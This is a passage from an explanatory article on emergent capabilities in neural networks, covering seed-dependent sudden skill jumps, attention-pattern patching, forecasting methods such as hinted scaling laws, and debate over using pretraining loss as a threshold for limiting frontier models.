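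Two other findings fit the hypothesis less well. Some features appeared at the same time even though the standard algorithm needs one to compute the other. Many quiet features became harder to detect in the runs with the most computation, so the networks may have replaced them with something else.

### Abilities that prompts don't reveal

Park and colleagues' image models had fully learned a skill before ordinary prompts could elicit it. The models had to draw a small blue object after seeing only large red, large blue and small red ones. The researchers compared ordinary prompts with two alternatives. They either added or subtracted the component for "blue" or "small" inside the model, or exaggerated the colour in the prompt, for example by asking for a stronger blue than any in training.

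Both methods began to work at around 6,000 training steps in all five runs. With ordinary prompts, some runs succeeded only after about 8,000 steps and others never did. In a harder test with photographs of faces, the model did not learn to draw women with hats from ordinary prompts in two million steps, but the researchers could get such pictures by changing its internal activity.

The delay seems to come from the part of the model that interprets the prompt. When Park and colleagues copied that part from the end of a successful run into earlier checkpoints, ordinary prompts began to work at about the same point in training as the other methods.

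Park and colleagues stress that this hidden ability also appeared suddenly, unlike the gradual progress inside parity and grokking networks. In their experiment, there is still a jump, but it comes earlier in training.

As with grokking, a sharp rise in a score is weak evidence that the learning was sudden. It is also weak evidence of when the learning happened, because a model may acquire a skill well before its behavior shows it.

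### Attention patterns and the patching test

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the internal change behind sudden jumps in what real language models can do. They used Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, training each size with ten random seeds. In one test, they gave the model a string of numbers, repeated the string without its last number, and checked whether the model's most probable next token was the missing number.

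The skill appeared abruptly, between two neighbouring checkpoints, which are 1,000 steps apart for most of training. Runs that differed only in their seeds learned it at very different times. Some of the smaller models never learned it within 143,000 steps, but all ten runs learned it at 160 and at 410 million parameters. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

The regular timing of induction heads does not contradict this. Aoyama and colleagues measured where a head puts its attention and found that correct answers came slightly later. Baherwani and colleagues' models also learned a simpler repetition task early, completing a word that had already appeared. Copying a longer string evidently requires more than the first induction head.

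To find out what had changed, the researchers compared the first checkpoint that solved a prompt with the one before it. For each attention head, they recorded its pattern in the later checkpoint, inserted that pattern into the earlier one, and measured how much more probable the right answer became. Inserting the patterns of the 16 most helpful heads together recovered most of the improvement, without any other change to the earlier checkpoint.

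For copying, two of the important heads went from spreading their attention almost evenly to showing clear patterns. One became a previous-token head, and the other attended to the token to be copied. Baherwani and colleagues report that the model needed both, so a model with only one gets little benefit. Both patterns became clear between the same two checkpoints, so the experiment can't show which came first.

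Similar changes appeared on three other tasks. One was continuing a numbered list, and another was working out who receives something in a sentence about John and Mary. Before the jump on the second of these, one head gave a lot of weight to "John", and afterwards it gave most of its weight to "Mary". A skill can therefore appear when a network corrects an existing pattern, as well as when it acquires a new one.

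The patching test gives the earlier checkpoint a lot of help. Most of the difficulty in a copying task is finding the right token, and the inserted patterns point to it. The researchers also chose which heads to patch by how much each one helped on that particular prompt. Still, the earlier checkpoint could turn the right pattern into the right answer, which means much of what the skill required was already in place.

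"Copying" may also be less of a single skill than its name suggests. The same model learned to complete different strings at different times. In the largest models, two copying prompts shared on average about 6 of their 16 most important heads. That is far more than chance would produce, but most of the heads still differed.

### Why patterns are hard to find

Baherwani and colleagues also trained transformers on artificial tasks for which they knew the right attention pattern. In one, each of 16 output bits was the parity of three of the 16 input bits. The loss fell in sudden drops as the network learned individual output bits, in an order that varied with the seed. When the researchers pushed the attention towards the right input bits, the loss fell smoothly, without plateaus.

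In another task, each cell in a row depended on a few neighbouring cells in the previous row. The rule was just as simple for longer rows, but the plateau lasted longer. With 512 cells, the model made no progress in 10,000 steps, but with the same kind of push, it began to learn after about 100 steps.

More attention heads helped on both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches separately, so a network with more heads is more likely to find the pattern. This would help explain why larger Pythia models learn earlier. But in Barak and colleagues' parity networks, extra width soon stopped shortening the wait before the skill appeared. Those networks amplified a weak signal instead of searching independently, so the effect of size may depend on the type of network.

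### Runs that learn and runs that don't

Ten seeds can show that timing varies, but they are too few to show how the outcomes are distributed. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers on addition, with 200 seeds at each size, and on counting, with 250. The addition models were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on adding 40-digit numbers. The counting models were trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested on producing 60.

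At many model sizes, the scores formed two clusters, one of runs that succeeded on the longer problems and one of runs that mostly failed. As the models got larger, the share of successful runs and their average score generally rose gradually. But the most common score jumped from low to high at the size where successes began to outnumber failures.

All-or-nothing scoring could make a continuous range of ability look like two clusters, as the mirage argument suggests. So Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer by the loss on its worst-predicted token, which changes continuously with the model's predictions, and they still found two clusters.

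Training a large language model from scratch 80 times was too expensive, so the researchers started with Qwen2.5, a family of pretrained models. They reset the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then trained further on a mix of news articles and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They repeated this with 80 random seeds.

| Model | Share of MMLU in the training data | Result across seeds |
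|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 5% | Most runs near 0% |
| 0.5 billion parameters | 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| 0.5 billion parameters | More than 20% | All runs around 25% or above |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 10% | All runs around 25% or above |

Guessing among four options would score 25%, so a run near 0% has failed to give answers in the required form. Much of the gap between the clusters comes from learning the test's format, and very little from knowing its subjects. The clusters also appeared in the loss on the answers, so they are not an effect of the scoring, and a statistical test rejected a single cluster (p < 0.001). The loss on general text formed only one cluster, so the runs differed much more in this skill than in overall quality.

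### Two ways to miss a skill

Random timing alone can split training runs into two clusters, those that have learned a skill and those that haven't. Suppose small models learn the skill at some point between steps 50,000 and 250,000, with every point equally likely, and training stops at step 143,000. About 47% of the runs will have learned it by then. If slightly larger models learn it between steps 40,000 and 200,000, the share is 64%, and if still larger ones learn it between steps 25,000 and 125,000, it is 100%. The share rises gradually with model size even though each run learns abruptly, and the runs that lack the skill would learn it with more training.

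Other runs may never succeed because the model has learned a different solution. Zhao and colleagues trained models on addition and counting until they mastered problems of the lengths used in training, but many still failed on longer ones. Their grammar experiment shows more clearly how this can happen, because the models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two rules. The correct rule moves the main verb's auxiliary, so "the dog who can't swim can run" becomes "can the dog who can't swim run?" The other rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first, which gives "can't the dog who swim can run?"

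Three-layer models scored around 70% on sentences where the rules disagree, and their scores did not form separate clusters. Most six-layer models scored 100%, and some scored 0%. The larger models were more consistent, but some consistently applied the wrong rule, like the younger children who judged the amount of water by its height. A low score therefore does not necessarily mean that a network is missing a component.

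### One run per size

Most scaling studies train only one model of each size. If outcomes are bimodal, the model size at which the jump appears depends on chance. For example, suppose a run scores 90% if it learns a skill and 5% if it doesn't, and the share of runs that learn it rises gradually over six sizes. With only one run at each size, the measured score would still jump from 5% to 90%.

| Model size | Runs that learn the skill | Average over many seeds | One possible series | Another possible series |
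|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 5% | 9% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 20% | 22% | 5% | 90% |
| 3 | 40% | 39% | 5% | 90% |
| 4 | 60% | 56% | 5% | 90% |
| 5 | 80% | 73% | 90% | 90% |
| 6 (largest) | 95% | 86% | 90% | 90% |

A researcher with the first series would report that the skill emerges at size 5, and one with the second would say size 2, even though both series come from the same gradual change in probability. With these numbers, about 55% of all series have a single jump from low to high, and nearly all the others include a larger model that does worse than a smaller one. In real runs on the counting task, Zhao and colleagues found one series that jumped sharply with size and another that improved almost in a straight line.

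Chance can also make larger models look worse on average. When the researchers widened the counting models, the average score fell over part of the range and then recovered. Successful runs kept improving with width, but fewer runs succeeded at middle widths.

These results create problems for both sides of the dispute over emergence. The two clusters remained separate under a continuous score, which should have merged them if the jumps came only from harsh scoring. There was also a wide range of sizes at which some runs succeeded and others failed. If the skill became available at one critical size, nearly all runs below that size should have failed and nearly all above it should have succeeded.

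The research does support a different threshold, one in model size. On addition, a cluster of highly successful runs appeared suddenly once the models had at least three layers, or at least two heads in each layer. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity for the skill. Most runs became successful only at larger sizes, so a single series of models could jump at a size well above the smallest that can learn the skill.

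The differences between seeds also complicate the original hypothesis. Two runs can train on the same kind of data for the same length of time and end in different clusters, so exposure to the lower skills does not guarantee the higher one. The failed run may have learned fewer of the components, or it may have learned them all and not combined them. Zhao and colleagues compared only the outcomes. To tell which happened, researchers would have to probe runs in both clusters for components such as carries, at checkpoints before the successful runs improved.

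## Whether new capabilities can be forecast

If researchers could detect a skill's components before the skill appears, they could predict when it will appear. Such predictions also test premise 4. If a skill appears because some known quantity reaches a critical value, measuring that quantity makes the change predictable. In the percolation model, a researcher who counts 0.9 links per skill can predict that the giant component will form after about 11% more links are added. Scores on four-skill tasks are all still zero at that point, so they can't be used to predict the change.

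If forecasts of new capabilities keep failing, probably nobody has found the right quantity to measure. But successful forecasts wouldn't prove that learning goes through phase transitions, because smooth curves are the easiest kind to extrapolate. Some true phase transitions, such as the freezing of supercooled water, also give little warning. Wei and colleagues made unpredictability part of their definition of an emergent ability, so an ability stops being emergent once someone can predict it.

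### Learning from models that score zero

The usual way to forecast a benchmark score is a downstream scaling law, which extends the trend in smaller models' scores to a larger model. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data and found a predictable trend in only 39% of cases. They also found that apparently harmless changes to the experimental set-up could change the trend completely.

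*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six forecasting methods on past data. Some predict a score directly from computation or release date, while others first predict a general measure of ability and then estimate the score from that. The general measure can keep improving while a particular score stays at zero. But estimating the score from it still requires some models that score above zero, to show how the two are related.

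In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used models too small to show an ability to predict whether larger models would have it. They fine-tuned small models on the task itself, which made the jump in performance appear in smaller models, and more fine-tuning data moved it further. They fitted a curve to this shift and extrapolated to estimate where the jump would occur with almost no fine-tuning. On some of four standard tests, they could tell whether models trained with up to four times the computation would have the ability. GPT-3's largest model used about thirteen times the computation of the next largest, so even with this method, researchers might not have predicted that it could add three-digit numbers.

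van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, made the questions easier instead of changing the models. They showed a model part of a worked solution, either the opening or the whole text with some words hidden, and called the share revealed the hint level, H. In a third method, a stronger model influenced the choice of each token. Accuracy rose smoothly with H, even for models that scored near zero without help.

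In its simplest form, their law is

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))),

where C is the logarithm (base 10) of the training computation and the three β's are constants. The full version adds a floor and a ceiling. Suppose β₁ is 2, β₂ is 8 and β₃ is −48. The law then gives these scores, with computation measured in FLOPs, or basic arithmetic operations:

| Training computation | No hint | H = 0.5 | H = 0.75 | H = 1 |
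|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ FLOPs | 0.005% | 0.2% | 1.8% | 12% |
| 10²⁰ FLOPs | 0.03% | 1.8% | 12% | 50% |
| 10²³ FLOPs | 12% | 88% | 98% | 99.8% |

The two smaller models score almost nothing without hints, but when they get hints, revealing another quarter of the solution raises their scores as much as a tenfold increase in computation. This relationship is enough to predict that the largest model will score 12% without hints.

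Van Adrichem and colleagues tested their forecasts on Delphi, a series of pretrained models with up to 25 billion parameters. Without hints, models trained with up to 10²² FLOPs scored at the noise floor on the GSM8K word problems. Using only models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs, the researchers predicted the 10²³-FLOP model's score of 25.9% to within 3 percentage points. A standard scaling law fitted to the same models was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when models trained with up to 10²² FLOPs were included. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints cut the median forecasting error from 21 points to 4.3.

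This counts against a sudden change in the models at the scale where scores take off. If the models had entered a new state at around 10²² FLOPs, a trend from models a hundred times smaller would probably not have held beyond that point. The full formula does bend sharply where accuracy starts to rise from its minimum, but the researchers could locate that bend from the smooth improvement of smaller models given hints.

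All these forecasts were for models that already existed. The method also needs a set of problems with known solutions or a stronger model to supply the hints. So it can help a developer predict how well a larger model will do on a task someone has thought to test, but it can't reveal unforeseen abilities.

### Forecasting a single training run

Scaling laws describe families of models, so they don't indicate when a particular run will learn a skill, and that timing depends partly on the run's random seed. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tried to predict the timing for induction heads, using the previous-token head as an early sign. Aoyama and colleagues' formula can't predict differences between seeds, because it gives the same answer for every run with the same batch size and text length.

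Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language with repeated passages, changing only the seed. A model counted as having learned to copy once repetition improved its predictions by at least 2 nats, which happened between steps 5,650 and 7,400. A measure of previous-token attention in the first layer served as an early warning. It reached the alarm threshold of 0.10 a median of 975 steps before the model learned to copy. The models reached this threshold in almost the same order as they learned to copy, with a rank correlation of 0.977.

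The training loss ranked the runs equally well, but even the best loss threshold gave only 50 steps' notice, and by then the model was already learning to copy.

Howe's final rule was that copying would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. Howe fixed the rule before training new models to test it. It was right for all ten runs of a wider model with less repetition in its training data, and for nine of ten runs on a different artificial language.

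A warning sign is not much use if it also appears in runs that never learn the skill. Howe therefore trained fifteen models that could not develop induction heads, ten on a language with no repetition and five with only one layer. The warning sign did not appear in any of them.

Howe then designed a language in which attending to the previous token was useful for reasons other than copying. In ten runs where the model could not learn to copy, the previous-token head formed anyway, so the alarm was false every time. Howe removed these false alarms by also requiring an early, slight improvement in copying. The combined rule gave no false alarms in twenty runs, across both kinds of language, where the model could not learn to copy, though twenty runs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 14%. In runs where the model did learn to copy in the new language, the rule gave a median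 warning of 1,900 steps.

In all ten runs that produced false alarms, the prerequisite was in place but the higher skill never followed. This matters for the original hypothesis as well as for forecasting, because it means that having a prerequisite is not enough to produce the skill that depends on it.

The fixed interval was also less general than it had seemed. Halving either the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the time between the alarm and the skill. A proportion worked better, with the alarm typically coming about 84% of the way to the skill across 80 runs. If the alarm goes off at step 5,000, copying should therefore appear at around step 5,950. An earlier warning would require predicting when the previous-token head itself will form.

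Howe also checked the published checkpoints of Pythia and two generations of OLMo. In all three families, the previous-token head formed before the model could copy. One OLMo 2 checkpoint, taken after 1 billion tokens, had the head but could not yet copy. But Howe concluded that public checkpoints cannot test forecasts for individual runs. The five Pythia series in the study had the same batch size and text length, had one run for each configuration, and all learned to copy after about 2.1 billion tokens.

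The results apply only to small models and to skills whose internal precursors researchers already know. Even in small networks, the approach sometimes failed. In one set of grokking experiments, networks that would never generalise showed more apparent progress than networks that were about to, and no forecasting rule could keep false alarms to 5%. For most of what a large language model does, nobody knows which components to monitor.

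### OpenAI's loss figures

Forecasts for the most advanced models rely on much less information. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that advances in AI come mainly from training models to predict text better. He proposes that developers track progress by perplexity, whose logarithm is the model's loss on unseen text after pretraining.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists most of the values that OpenAI gave. A Chinese article, 虎嗅网's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026), describes the abilities that appeared below 0.8.

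| Log-perplexity | Model or ability |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 |
| Below 0.8 | Transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity |
| About 0.76 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| About 0.68 to 0.70 | Further transformative abilities expected |

OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year. According to 虎嗅网, at about 0.76, solutions suddenly began appearing one after another in the company's internal messages.

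If the logarithm is the natural one, as is usual, a loss of 0.99 means that the model gave each correct token a probability of about 37% on average (the geometric mean), and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%. These probabilities multiply, so over a passage of 100 tokens, the model with the lower loss gives the exact text a probability about ten billion times higher. A small, smooth fall in loss could therefore have large effects on long tasks without any threshold.

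### Thresholds or labels?

Claiming a threshold in the strict sense at a loss of 0.76 would require evidence that the change becomes sharper as some measure of size increases. A weaker claim would be that models generally gain the ability at that loss, regardless of their size or how long they train. Du and colleagues had some evidence for the weaker claim about their threshold of 2.2, because they compared models of three sizes throughout training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed the losses OpenAI published for 13 models. These are all finished models from one company, so comparing them can't separate the effect of loss from everything else that changed between them.

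Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that nobody had known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI added the labels for values up to 0.76 to the curve afterwards.

The burst of mathematical results could be partly due to loss falling faster. Cotra and Denain of METR, which evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.80 to 0.76 would take almost two years at the old rate, but takes about three months at the new one. So the results would have come in a rush even if success on open problems rose smoothly as loss fell.

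That acceleration also has an ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the acceleration reflects one company's delay and recovery, and isn't evidence about how networks learn. gw treats this as the default explanation but doesn't claim to be certain of it.

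Solving an open problem is also an all-or-nothing measure, like clearing the athlete's hurdle, and human mathematicians set the height. A model gets no credit for proving results they have already proved, so its score stays at zero until it can prove something they could not, and may then rise quickly.

Only the range from 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast, and it is vague because it doesn't specify an ability. Almost any major advance would appear to confirm it. If loss kept falling at 0.156 a year, it would take about five to six months to go from 0.76 to that range, and models would probably gain some important new ability in that time whether or not there was a threshold. A proper test would require naming the task and the score beforehand, as Howe did with copying.

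The measurements also have problems. OpenAI tests its models on a small set of its own code, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the figures may not account for a change in how the models divide text into tokens. If the same text were divided into 10% fewer tokens, loss per token would rise by 11% even if the model predicted the text equally well. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though the blog expresses doubt about this.

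### What reinforcement learning does to the link

Loss is measured before reinforcement learning, which can greatly improve a model's abilities. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki with loss data from Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool and says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objects to using it as the basis for a limit.

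Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. These are the figures in a Japanese report, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026):

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
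| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 140 |

o3 has almost the same loss as GPT-4o but scores 22 points higher on the index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so a model's loss alone doesn't determine what it can do.

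This rules out a single loss value at which every model gains a given ability, but there could still be a threshold that depends on both loss and the amount of reinforcement learning. Water boils at 100°C at sea level and at about 90°C at 3,000 metres, where air pressure is lower, and boiling is a phase transition at both altitudes. Similarly, more reinforcement learning might let a model gain an ability at a higher loss. To find such a threshold, researchers would have to vary pretraining and reinforcement learning separately and test each combination for the same ability. The published figures don't include this comparison.

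Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimated how much models improve without any change in loss. The study covered 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured how well the underlying pretrained models predicted new text (their perplexity). A linear formula using perplexity and release date accounted for 90% of the variation in the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, 52% of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models.

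The good fit suggests that overall ability improves gradually as loss falls, but an index that averages many tests would hide a jump in any one of them. The results hardly changed when Ivanov measured perplexity on web text instead of code, so OpenAI's use of code may matter less than critics fear.

Loss and capability have also changed pace at different times. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best scores on Epoch's capability index to April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. When it began to fall quickly in 2026, two capability indices, including Epoch's, stayed on trend.

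METR hypothesizes that the second mismatch arises because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for example to reason before answering. Loss doesn't capture this, since it measures how well a model predicts existing text. The Swedish site Techkoll describes the hypothesis in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

### Setting limits by loss

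Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. If dangerous abilities appeared at known thresholds, developers could set each limit just before one. The published values don't show where any such threshold lies. A limit at 0.70, for example, would only mark the start of the range where OpenAI expects further changes, and a dangerous ability could appear before or after that limit.

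Developers could also keep making models more capable without crossing the limit. A cap on perplexity would at most halve the pace of progress if Ivanov's estimate applies to the most advanced models, which he says is far from certain. Kaplan adds that a cap would push developers towards reinforcement learning. He thinks this may be more dangerous, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Each company also measures loss on its own code, so the same number would set different limits for OpenAI and Anthropic.
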